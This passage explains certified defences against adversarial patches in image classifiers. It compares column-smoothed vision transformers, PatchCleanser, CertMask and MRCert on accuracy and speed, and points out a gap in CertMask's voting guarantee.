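The factor of 2 arises because each vote that moves from the winner to its rival cuts the lead by two. If the patch can change 50 votes, the winner therefore needs a lead of more than 100. Suppose 165 copies vote for "dog", 40 for "wolf" and 19 for other labels. In the worst case, the patch moves 50 votes from dog to wolf, and dog still wins by 115 to 90. If the votes were 150 and 60, the same patch could make wolf win by 110 to 100, so there would be no certificate. The proof holds for any patch content, so knowing the defence doesn't help the attacker.

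ViTs suit this method well because they can drop the masked tokens, whereas a CNN has to process the blank area too. A 19-pixel column usually touches 28 of the 196 image patches and never more than 42. The remaining tokens keep their position embeddings, which encode where each patch belongs in the image. With 28 image tokens and the class token, each attention head compares 29 · 29 = 841 pairs instead of 38,809 for the full image. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and the time to classify 1,024 images.

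| Model, with 19-pixel columns | Clean (%) | Certified, 2% patches (%) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.5 | 18.3 | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 63.5 | 31.6 | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 61.4 | 28.1 | 694.5 |
| ViT-B | 69.3 | 38.3 | 31.5 |

The ViTs are faster and more accurate than CNNs of similar size, but the guarantee still lowers clean accuracy and increases running time. An ordinary ViT-B reaches 81.8% clean accuracy and takes 0.95 seconds. Using only every tenth column cuts the certified model's time to 3.2 seconds, but also reduces its certified accuracy to 36.9%.

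Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, while the robust accuracy reported for other defences is an upper bound, so certified accuracy may look low in comparison. The smoothed ViT-B has a certified accuracy of 43.8% against patches covering up to 1% of the image, which includes any patch the size of one token. Patch-Fool reduces the accuracy of an undefended DeiT-B to 18.95% with one patch of that size.

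PatchCleanser hides much less of the image. It uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one covers the patch wherever it is, and classifies a copy of the image under each mask. If the labels disagree, it tests each copy whose label differs from the majority by adding every second mask in turn. It accepts that copy's label if no second mask changes it, and otherwise keeps the majority label. If the model classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, the copy whose first mask hides the patch gets the correct label and keeps it under every second mask. A copy with a wrong label changes to the correct one when a second mask hides the patch.

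*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists PatchCleanser's ImageNet accuracy as 83.9% on clean images and its certified accuracy as 62.1% against patches covering 2% of the image. *STRAP-ViT* ranks its own 78.8% above this certified accuracy, but the 78.8% was measured against one attack, whereas the 62.1% is guaranteed for every possible patch of that size.

The highest recent figure is 75.5%, which *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports for a ViT-B/16 with 84.5% clean accuracy. The method classifies copies of the image, each with one mask applied, and exactly six masks cover each possible patch. When the copies get different labels, the method returns a label that appears exactly six times, assuming these are the copies in which the mask hides the patch. But a patch might make six other copies agree on a wrong label and leave the rest correct. The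 method would then return the wrong label even though a large majority of copies had the correct one. The paper's theorems concern how often the masks cover a patch, and they don't rule this out.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *MRCert* that agreement under single masks guarantees that a defence notices a harmful patch, but that recovering the label takes pairs of masks. PatchCleanser's 62.1% is the safer figure for recovering the label unless someone proves CertMask's voting rule sound.

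These guarantees also depend on how accurately the model classifies masked images. PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic-sign images for two ordinarily trained CNNs, according to *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026). Training the CNNs on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, and reduced clean accuracy by at most 2.4 points.

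All these certificates apply only to a single patch of limited size. Two separate patches can touch more columns than the proof allows for, and a faint perturbation touches all of them, so the vote offers no guarantee against PGD or SAGA.

Another difficulty is that a system in use may receive images that already contain a patch. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a patch changes the model's label on an image that PatchCleanser had certified, the patched image can't pass the same check. PatchCleanser would still return the right label, but without a certificate to show that it was right. Their method combines up to four masks and can certify patched versions of 35.1% of ImageNet images, for patches 16 pixels wide.
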